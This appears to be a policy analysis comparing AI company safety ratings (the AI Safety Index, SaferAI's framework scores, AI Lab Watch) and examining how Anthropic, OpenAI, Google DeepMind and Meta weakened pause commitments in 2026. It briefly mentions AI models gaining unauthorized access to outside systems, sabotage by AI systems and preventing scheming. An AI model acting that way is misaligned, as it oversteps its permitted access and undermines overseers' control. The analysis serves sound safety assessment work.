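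This selection should affect the level of the grades more than their order. Because the Index uses absolute scales, a panel of worried experts may give every company a lower grade than a less worried panel would. Russell, who wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is as low as one in a hundred million, says that AI executives admit it could be one in ten or even one in three. Every company fails by his standard, but a reviewer who would accept a risk of one in ten thousand might give a higher grade to a company with good safeguards. Both could still agree that Anthropic has published more relevant research than xAI.

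The order could change for a company that rejects the premise. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral's F for lacking a strategy for superintelligence is fair only if they are wrong. Even if they are right, that would not excuse its F in Risk Assessment, because a company that thinks its models can't do serious harm has good reason to test them and publish the results.

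Publishing the evidence protects against bias more than the choice of panel does, because anyone can read the grading sheets and scales and award their own grades. A university could give them to seven experts who doubt that catastrophic risk is near, and compare their grades with the original panel's. If both panels ranked the companies in the same order, the reviewers' opinions would matter much less. If they didn't, the comparison would show which domains' grades depend most on who is grading.

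### Company replies

Companies have rarely challenged specific grades in public. After the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent, for its article *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, that it worked with independent experts to build strong safeguards and tested its models rigorously. Reviewers had largely agreed about the testing, giving OpenAI a B in Risk Assessment, one of its two best grades. OpenAI's statement doesn't address its D in Existential Safety.

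Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it said contained specific protocols for finding and reducing severe risks before they appear. Reviewers had given that framework a C+. In Summer 2026 they gave an updated version a C and said it lacked "clear decision-making authority". Google and the reviewers could both be right, because a framework can have detailed procedures but no rule on who can stop a release when the chief executive wants to go ahead. The Independent also asked Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai for comment, but its article contains no reply from them.

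Mistral has made the most substantial objection. It told Axios that its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add the safety controls their situation requires. It also said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them.

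The argument about concentrated power is serious, but the Index gives Mistral little credit for it. The institute counts released weights as support for outside researchers, but only as part of one indicator. A reviewer who feared a few companies controlling AI more than criminals misusing it might reasonably rank open developers much higher.

The argument about customers adding their own controls is weaker. It works for a bank that wants a safe assistant for its staff, but not for someone who downloads the model to do harm, because that person will not add any controls. It also doesn't account for all of Mistral's low grades, since an open developer can test its models before release and publish a framework just as a closed one can.

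Mistral's benchmark results also suggest that openness isn't the main explanation. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also develop open models, each led one of the four sets on which Mistral came last. These tests may underrate the safety of models that customers will make safer, but that applies to all three companies' models. However, Whitehead reported that open models generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests, so the Index isn't the only rating in which they compare badly.

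EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, made a similar complaint about Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, arguing that it is biased towards companies that run their models as a service. Many of the index's questions concern the moderation of such services, and it rewards companies for publishing long documents that are of little use to researchers. EleutherAI's main example was GPT-4, which received half of the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although in EleutherAI's view OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model.

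The same criticism applies to parts of the AI Safety Index. Requiring a company to publish system prompts and protect users' data makes sense if it runs a chatbot, but less sense if its customers run the model on their own computers. The criticism doesn't apply to the six indicators in Risk Assessment, where Mistral got an F.

Nine companies are too few to work out how much releasing open models lowers a developer's score. Mistral and the three Chinese companies all develop open models, and they take four of the bottom five places. But only one of the four answered the survey, none has published a safety framework, and none is American. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

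### Chinese companies and Chinese law

The five American-owned companies scored an average of 1.78, and the three Chinese ones averaged 0.74. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. That describes the failures fairly, but it leaves out the gap of about a full letter grade between the American and Chinese averages. Not every American company outscored the Chinese ones, since xAI finished below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

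Some of the gap may come from the kind of evidence the Index uses. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones but face more binding rules. These require them to file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments before deployment. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. A Chinese company's most detailed safety documents may therefore go to a regulator and never appear on its website.

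The institute tries to correct for this by telling reviewers how much force each type of Chinese rule has in practice. For example, one national standard on the security of generative AI is formally voluntary, but companies use its methods to meet their legal duties, and regulators refer to it when they judge compliance. A reviewer who treated it like an American voluntary pledge would underestimate its force. The institute also warns that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws, and leaves that judgment to the reviewers.

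The institute reports that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them, so a company could obey every rule without ever testing whether its model would resist human control. Chinese law therefore gives graders good reason to excuse missing public documents on content moderation or data security, but little reason to be lenient when grading Existential Safety.

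Some of the indicators in Information Sharing favour companies outside China. One is whether a company has submitted a report under a G7 framework. The grading sheet notes that the Chinese companies aren't based in a G7 country, so reviewers can excuse them. Another is whether the company has signed the EU's code of practice. The staff's scores for whistleblowing policies, in Governance & Accountability, also draw partly on EU law. Reviewers might differ in how much of this they discount for Alibaba Cloud. Yi Zeng of Renmin University is the only panel member based in China.

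The institute's written advice isn't well tailored to the Chinese companies. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek receive the same three recommendations in the same words, including the remark that the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". But all three are subject to the same national law, and in Safety Frameworks Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- while DeepSeek got an F. The reviewers' comments suggest the grades differ because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

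The same advice calls complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity". That is harsh if it means a company should distrust its regulator, and American companies would get credit for following strict rules. But it is reasonable for the risks in the Existential Safety domain, because if the government has no rules on loss of control and the company waits for some, nobody is working out how to prevent it.

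## Do other ratings of the same companies agree?

Other raters put the leading companies in much the same order as the Index does. Anthropic comes first in the two most detailed alternatives, SaferAI's study of safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one person. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters mostly read the same public documents and share some data.

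### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It rated six companies on a scale from zero to five, and xAI got zero, as TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. For those ratings, SaferAI's researchers considered everything the companies had published. They now score only the companies' safety frameworks, partly because the old approach could favour companies that publish a lot.

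Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied the new method to twelve companies. All twelve had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a framework, and had done so. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise but had not published one. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

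- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which test results would trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and how the company will check that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who audits.

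Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it gives limited information, and 75 if it gives substantial detail with only minor gaps. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a hedged one ("we may").

The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, the relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that disagrees with a score can see which sentence in its framework the researchers found inadequate. Companies can't check their Index grades this way, because the reviewers' individual grades and weights are confidential.

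| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
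| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that copies the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues think this shows that companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and airlines have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that AI companies could imitate. In analysis and evaluation, even the imaginary company gets only 39 per cent, possibly because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

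The 54 per cent probably overstates what is feasible. If the graders sometimes misjudged, the highest of twelve scores will tend to be one where they were too generous. Some of the best provisions also come from companies that may never have to act on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the top score. The researchers point out that a company with less capable models can make ambitious promises that demand little of it.

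Small differences in the table mean little. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, for example, comes entirely from governance, where both companies score below the median.

### How one criterion works

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, at least in words. The company's framework must define a tolerance for every type of risk it covers, but describing a scenario is enough.

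Meta scored 75 per cent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gives a threshold for misuse (the hundred deaths or billion dollars of damage mentioned earlier) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it doesn't define, and it says it has no explicit criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment.

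These scores are easy to follow but open to dispute. Meta's list shows which outcomes the company wants to prevent but not how much risk of them it would accept, so a stricter grader might have given it 25.

A separate criterion addresses this problem by asking companies to state a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. A company could meet it by promising, for example, to keep the yearly chance of an incident that kills a thousand people below one in a million. No company scored more than 10 per cent. OpenAI scored 10 per cent for putting numbers on "severe harm", but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether its safeguards are strong enough.

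### What the frameworks leave out

Companies did even worse on looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Nine of the twelve scored zero and the other three scored 10 per cent. Most frameworks cover two to four known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for finding new ones. OpenAI once had such a process in the first version of its framework, which provided for a team effort to find and add new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

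Loss of control was the weakest area among the safeguards. The median score for measures against it was 6 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 30 per cent. The statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind honestly describe an unsolved problem but don't amount to safeguards. OpenAI lists properties that a safe system would have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but doesn't explain how it would achieve or measure them. Anthropic promises to develop an "affirmative case" that its system is safe, but gives no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind says it is researching the problem.

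All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. This fits the survey answers in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their control over testers' reports.

The frameworks also leave the most important decisions to the companies' leaders. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can accept any remaining risk and decide without the group's involvement. Most companies hedge their promises to pause in a similar way.

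### Promises, quality and follow-through

Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could get high marks for setting a danger threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass, or for promising an outside audit and then choosing an incompetent auditor.

The scores also don't reflect whether companies keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. California's SB 53 may help enforce such commitments, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since changing "will" to "may" reduces a company's legal risk, even though it loses points with SaferAI.

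xAI made changes of this kind in August 2025. An earlier draft of its framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the final version says it "may" do so. Google DeepMind also became vaguer. It replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost points. SaferAI is well placed to detect such changes because it keeps its criteria fixed, whereas the Index has changed its indicators several times.

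The scores can go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, but Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is still based on a policy from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Summer 2026 Index is therefore a better guide to what Anthropic now promises.

SaferAI's method has two further weaknesses. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed many mistakes, but it doesn't show how closely graders working alone would agree. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this, and the framework may well be good, but a company that gets help from the people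 who set the criteria will naturally meet more of them.

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2024 would address quality more directly. It has seven criteria, and three indicators on average for each:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
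| Can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders would judge credibility, for instance, by looking for a convincing explanation of how each part of the framework leads to acceptable risk. Grades run from A to F, including an E, and depend partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework gets a C if the effort falls just short. Following current best practice would not guarantee a good grade. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal policy might be not to train any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

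Alaga and colleagues give sample grades to five imaginary frameworks and do not grade any real companies. Their rubric weights all seven criteria equally, although they doubt that the criteria are equally important. It also requires much more expert judgment than SaferAI's checklist.

Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That may be true of most frameworks, but it doesn't follow from their method. A framework that sets its danger threshold far too high could do well with SaferAI, though it ought to fail on credibility.

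### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone. When he launched it in April 2024, it was "unincorporated, unfunded" and independent of any organisation, as Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, put it. In May 2025 he replaced the original scorecard with a new one, which covers companies' actions as well as their policies. These were the weights and scores for five of the seven companies on 13 July 2025, according to AI Lab Watch (2025):

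| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
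| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Microsoft scored 3 per cent and DeepSeek 1 per cent. Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important he thought it was for safety and how much one could learn about it from the evidence. Unlike in the Index, a company can't raise its score by handling ordinary harms well, because almost everything on the scorecard concerns extreme risks.

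Anthropic's lead comes mainly from testing its models and supporting research. Those two categories contribute 21 of its 27 points. Three other categories cover the safeguards themselves, against scheming, misuse and theft, and have a combined weight of 45 per cent. Anthropic's average across them is:

(21 × 3 + 12 × 12 + 12 × 3) ÷ 45 = 5.4 per cent

By the same calculation, Google DeepMind gets 6.1 per cent and OpenAI 2.3 per cent. So Google DeepMind is barely ahead of Anthropic on the categories closest to preparedness, and both scores are very poor. The scorecard provides no good evidence that Anthropic had the best safeguards, although a reader who looked only at the overall ranking would conclude that it did.

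Security scores also depend heavily on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI 40 per cent each for the measures the companies describe against theft. Amazon got 74 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies, largely because it devotes nearly three pages to the subject and names its encryption standards. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 3 per cent and OpenAI zero, because Stein-Perlman was judging whether companies were preparing to resist the world's most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services.

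Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many scores, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value.

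Another reader asked what a score of 37 per cent, or even 100 per cent, meant. OpenAI's score of 5 per cent for preventing misuse means that it had done very little of what Stein-Perlman thought it should do, weighted by his own judgment. The score is useful to anyone who trusts his judgment or reads the details behind it, but it is not an estimate of the share of attacks OpenAI would stop or of how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe.

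He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. His notice gives no reason and leaves open whether he will return or hand the site to someone else. His profile on a forum says he is now researching donation opportunities. The scores had changed little by the time he stopped. OpenAI's score for preventing misuse had risen from 5 to 9 per cent, and Google DeepMind still had the highest score for preventing scheming, at 8 per cent. The scorecard predates most of the events of 2026, and its end shows the risk of relying on a rating that one person produces without funding.

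### Comparing the rankings

Only five companies appear in both of these ratings and the Index. The table shows their scores, with their rank among the five in brackets. The Index scores are from the Winter 2025 edition, which came out in the same month as SaferAI's study. The AI Lab Watch scores are about five months older.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
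|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 21% (2) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 3% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies without ties:

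correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

SaferAI's study and the Index agree on the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI. They differ by one place for Google DeepMind and xAI, and by two for Meta. The squared differences add up to 6, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

Agreement that looks fairly high can arise by chance when only five companies are compared. Of the 120 ways to rank them, 14 would match the Index at least as well as SaferAI's ranking does, so two raters who ranked the companies at random would agree at least this closely about 12 per cent of the time.

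The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in score. xAI was only 0.07 points ahead of Meta in the Winter 2025 Index, and the correlation would have been 0.9 if Meta had been ahead. Meta overtook xAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), so SaferAI's ranking matches that edition better than the Winter 2025 one, which was published at the same time as SaferAI's.

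The ratings disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead, while the other two put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework says more about how a model could cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language. The other ratings also consider things like published research, where Google DeepMind is much stronger. Both assessments could be right, since a company can do good research and still write a vague policy.

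The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is a better comparison for AI Lab Watch because it is from the same month. It placed OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind overall, while Stein-Perlman placed Google DeepMind ahead. But in Existential Safety, Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F, which matches his order. This is some evidence that the Existential Safety domain captured what a specialist in extreme risks cared about, and that the other five domains sometimes obscured it in the overall grade.

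The raters agree much less about how good the companies are in absolute terms. Anthropic's score was 62 per cent of the maximum in the Index (2.67), 34 per cent from SaferAI and 27 per cent from AI Lab Watch. These figures aren't directly comparable because the scales are different. SaferAI compares companies with what a mature, dangerous industry would do, and even its imaginary best company would get barely half marks. But a company's absolute level matters more than its rank in judging whether it is prepared, and the ratings have no common standard for that level.

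### Why agreement is weak confirmation

The ratings are not independent, because the Index takes evidence on frameworks from SaferAI and used AI Lab Watch's tracker to count safety papers. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a commitment, or the tracker left out a paper, the Index's reviewers might never have seen it. Shared evidence therefore explains part of the agreement between the Index and the other two ratings, at least in those domains.

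Even without this borrowing, all three rely mainly on what companies publish. Suppose, using an invented figure, that public documents make the less prepared of two companies look better prepared in one comparison out of five. If three raters each had independent evidence that was wrong equally often, all three would be wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of comparisons. If they all read the same public documents, and read them perfectly, all three would be wrong in 20 per cent, and adding a fourth rater who read those documents would not lower that figure.

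Alder, the hypothetical company that keeps its excellent safeguards secret, would score near the bottom of all three ratings, and readers could easily mistake the three low scores for strong confirmation that it was careless.

The Index includes a survey, which the other two lack, but its answers also come from the companies. An audit, which Alaga and colleagues list as one way to apply their rubric, would be a much better check. The auditor would have access to confidential documents and key employees, and so could discover that a company's published account was wrong. If an audit ranked the companies in the same order as the Index, that would be much stronger evidence than the three existing ratings together.

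The raters may also share assumptions. Stein-Perlman says on his site that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and several of the Index's reviewers have said similar things. Raters with this concern may credit the same kinds of research and policies, whether or not these would work. That could help explain why companies with large safety teams do well in all the ratings.

The agreement about loss of control is more informative. In SaferAI's study, the median score for safeguards against it was 6 per cent. Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 8 per cent for preventing scheming, and no company got more than a D+ for Existential Safety in the Summer 2026 Index. The raters still relied on public documents, but the lack of a published plan is stronger evidence here than a lack of published detail about protecting model weights, because a company could outline a convincing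 plan without helping thieves. Z.ai's unpublished strategy shows that a company can have a strategy without publishing it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published dozens of safety papers and still no such plan, most likely because they don't have one.

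## Did the grades anticipate what companies did in 2026?

The Index can be checked against events, which, unlike other ratings, don't depend on how anyone reads a company's documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received the four highest grades in the Summer 2026 edition. Two developments at these companies bear directly on preparedness. By mid-2026, all four had weakened their promises to stop development if it became too dangerous, and during the year, AI models from each of them got into outside systems without authorization.

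High grades therefore didn't predict which companies would keep their promises or avoid serious failures. This is weaker evidence against the grades than it seems, because a company can only break a promise it has made, and the public only hears of failures that someone finds and discloses.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the company's original statement that this system implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

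Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone:

| Dangerous capability | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
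| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access, for example inside an AI company | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong case that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
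| Automating the work of top research teams | Log and search all critical development work, test alignment, research stronger security, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong case that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic also expects to meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It expects only to lead the industry on automated research.

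Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's safeguards are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would be no harder for Anthropic to adopt, the company will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

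The promises do not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the company says one is likely enough that it wants to prepare for it. The promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. If it had four serious competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of getting it about all four. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

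Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular Risk Reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By 2 April 2026, it had met two of the goals by launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals, which was sensible because starting a project doesn't make anything more secure.

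The Risk Reports are a more substantial addition. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, it must explain that reasoning. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Outsiders could then see that the company had knowingly accepted a high risk, though they couldn't stop the company from doing so.

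### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had reached one. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.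 Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND calls SL5, its highest level of protection for model weights, "currently not possible".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, describes another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

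The argument about stopping alone concerns the total risk from AI rather than Anthropic's preparedness. If Anthropic paused development and a careless competitor took the lead, the world might well be in more danger, but Anthropic itself would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. A grader of individual companies could therefore mark Anthropic down for dropping the promise even if dropping it was right.

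The argument about incentives does concern preparedness, since a company that is reluctant to admit a model is dangerous may apply safeguards too late. But Anthropic says that in unclear cases it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and that the burden was reasonable. The incentive would matter more at higher levels, where the safeguards might be far more burdensome.

A less ambitious policy can give more protection if the company is more likely to follow it. The framework in the earlier example provided protection 45 per cent of the time, because the company was only half likely to follow it. If a weaker framework worked 55 per cent of the time when followed, and the company was 90 per cent likely to follow it, it would provide protection 49.5 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and because Anthropic dropped the promise before it was tested, nobody will find out whether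 the company would have kept it. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters for weapons-related requests, so binding requirements seem to have changed its behaviour at least once.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Almost a year earlier, in its April 2025 update, OpenAI had said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

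These conditions are stricter than the word "may" implies, but they get easier to meet as other companies offer dangerous capabilities. Once a capability is available elsewhere, a second company that offers it may add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's framework still provides for halting development at its "Critical" level.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In the April 2026 version, the company says it will release a model only after an unnamed internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Meta now allows development to continue with mitigations at a threshold where the company would once have stopped.

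All four companies signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. They agreed to pledge not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. That pledge has no exception for when competitors are careless, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it. OpenAI's clause would be too, if OpenAI ever used it.

The institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable terms. None offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

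Only some of this is a fair test of the Winter 2025 grades, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025. OpenAI's clause was already seven months old by then, so reviewers could read it. Anthropic's change came three months after the cut-off, and its C+ for Safety Frameworks, the same grade OpenAI and Google DeepMind received, did not particularly indicate that the change was coming.

The history of Anthropic's policy might have been a better guide. All three revisions between October 2024 and May 2025 relaxed a requirement. The first extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. The second dropped a commitment to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The third excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some revisions also added requirements,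 such as a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even so, a forecaster who counted the relaxations would have had good reason to expect another relaxation.

The other companies had promised much less. xAI's framework doesn't require it to stop when a model crosses a threshold, on the grounds that the expected benefits may outweigh the risks. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework. A test that counted only broken or weakened promises would therefore favour companies that promise nothing.

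### A better grade for a weaker promise

Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a B- in Summer 2026, although one reviewer said the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers criticised all four companies for weakening their pledges, so those criticisms can't explain why the grades moved in different directions.

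Anthropic's rise is probably due mainly to more detail. Reviewers judged its framework the most detailed and praised its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and analysis of threats. The grading sheet covered both the Responsible Scaling Policy and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026, which the company uses to meet legal requirements. The compliance framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has its own threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to new laws rather than to Anthropic's voluntary policy.

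OpenAI may have missed out on similar credit. On 28 May, six days before the cut-off for evidence, OpenAI (2026) published its own document on how its practices fit the new laws. The headings of the Safety Frameworks tables list only the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 for OpenAI. That framework had also been available for the Winter 2025 edition, so it is reassuring that OpenAI's grade didn't change.

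Reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for outside checks. About once a year, the company will pay an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether they worked. Outside experts will also review some Risk Reports and publish their comments, which Anthropic will request within 30 days. These experts can't have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The rules are good, and stricter than anything the survey revealed about how companies choose outside testers.

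But the promise of expert review is conditional too. It applies only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. Anthropic decides which of its models are highly capable, and its own leaders or oversight bodies decide whether the public version leaves out too much. When it published the policy, the company said its current models didn't require such a review, though it was already running pilots. The higher grade therefore partly reflects a safeguard that Anthropic might not have to use for some time.

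The change of panel could also have produced the rise. If four of five reviewers had given Anthropic a B- in Winter 2025 and the fifth a C, its domain score would have been 2.56, a C+. If the fifth had then left, the score would have risen to 2.7, a B-, with no change in the framework. But a generally more lenient panel would probably also have raised Google DeepMind's grade, which fell, so the new documents are a more likely explanation.

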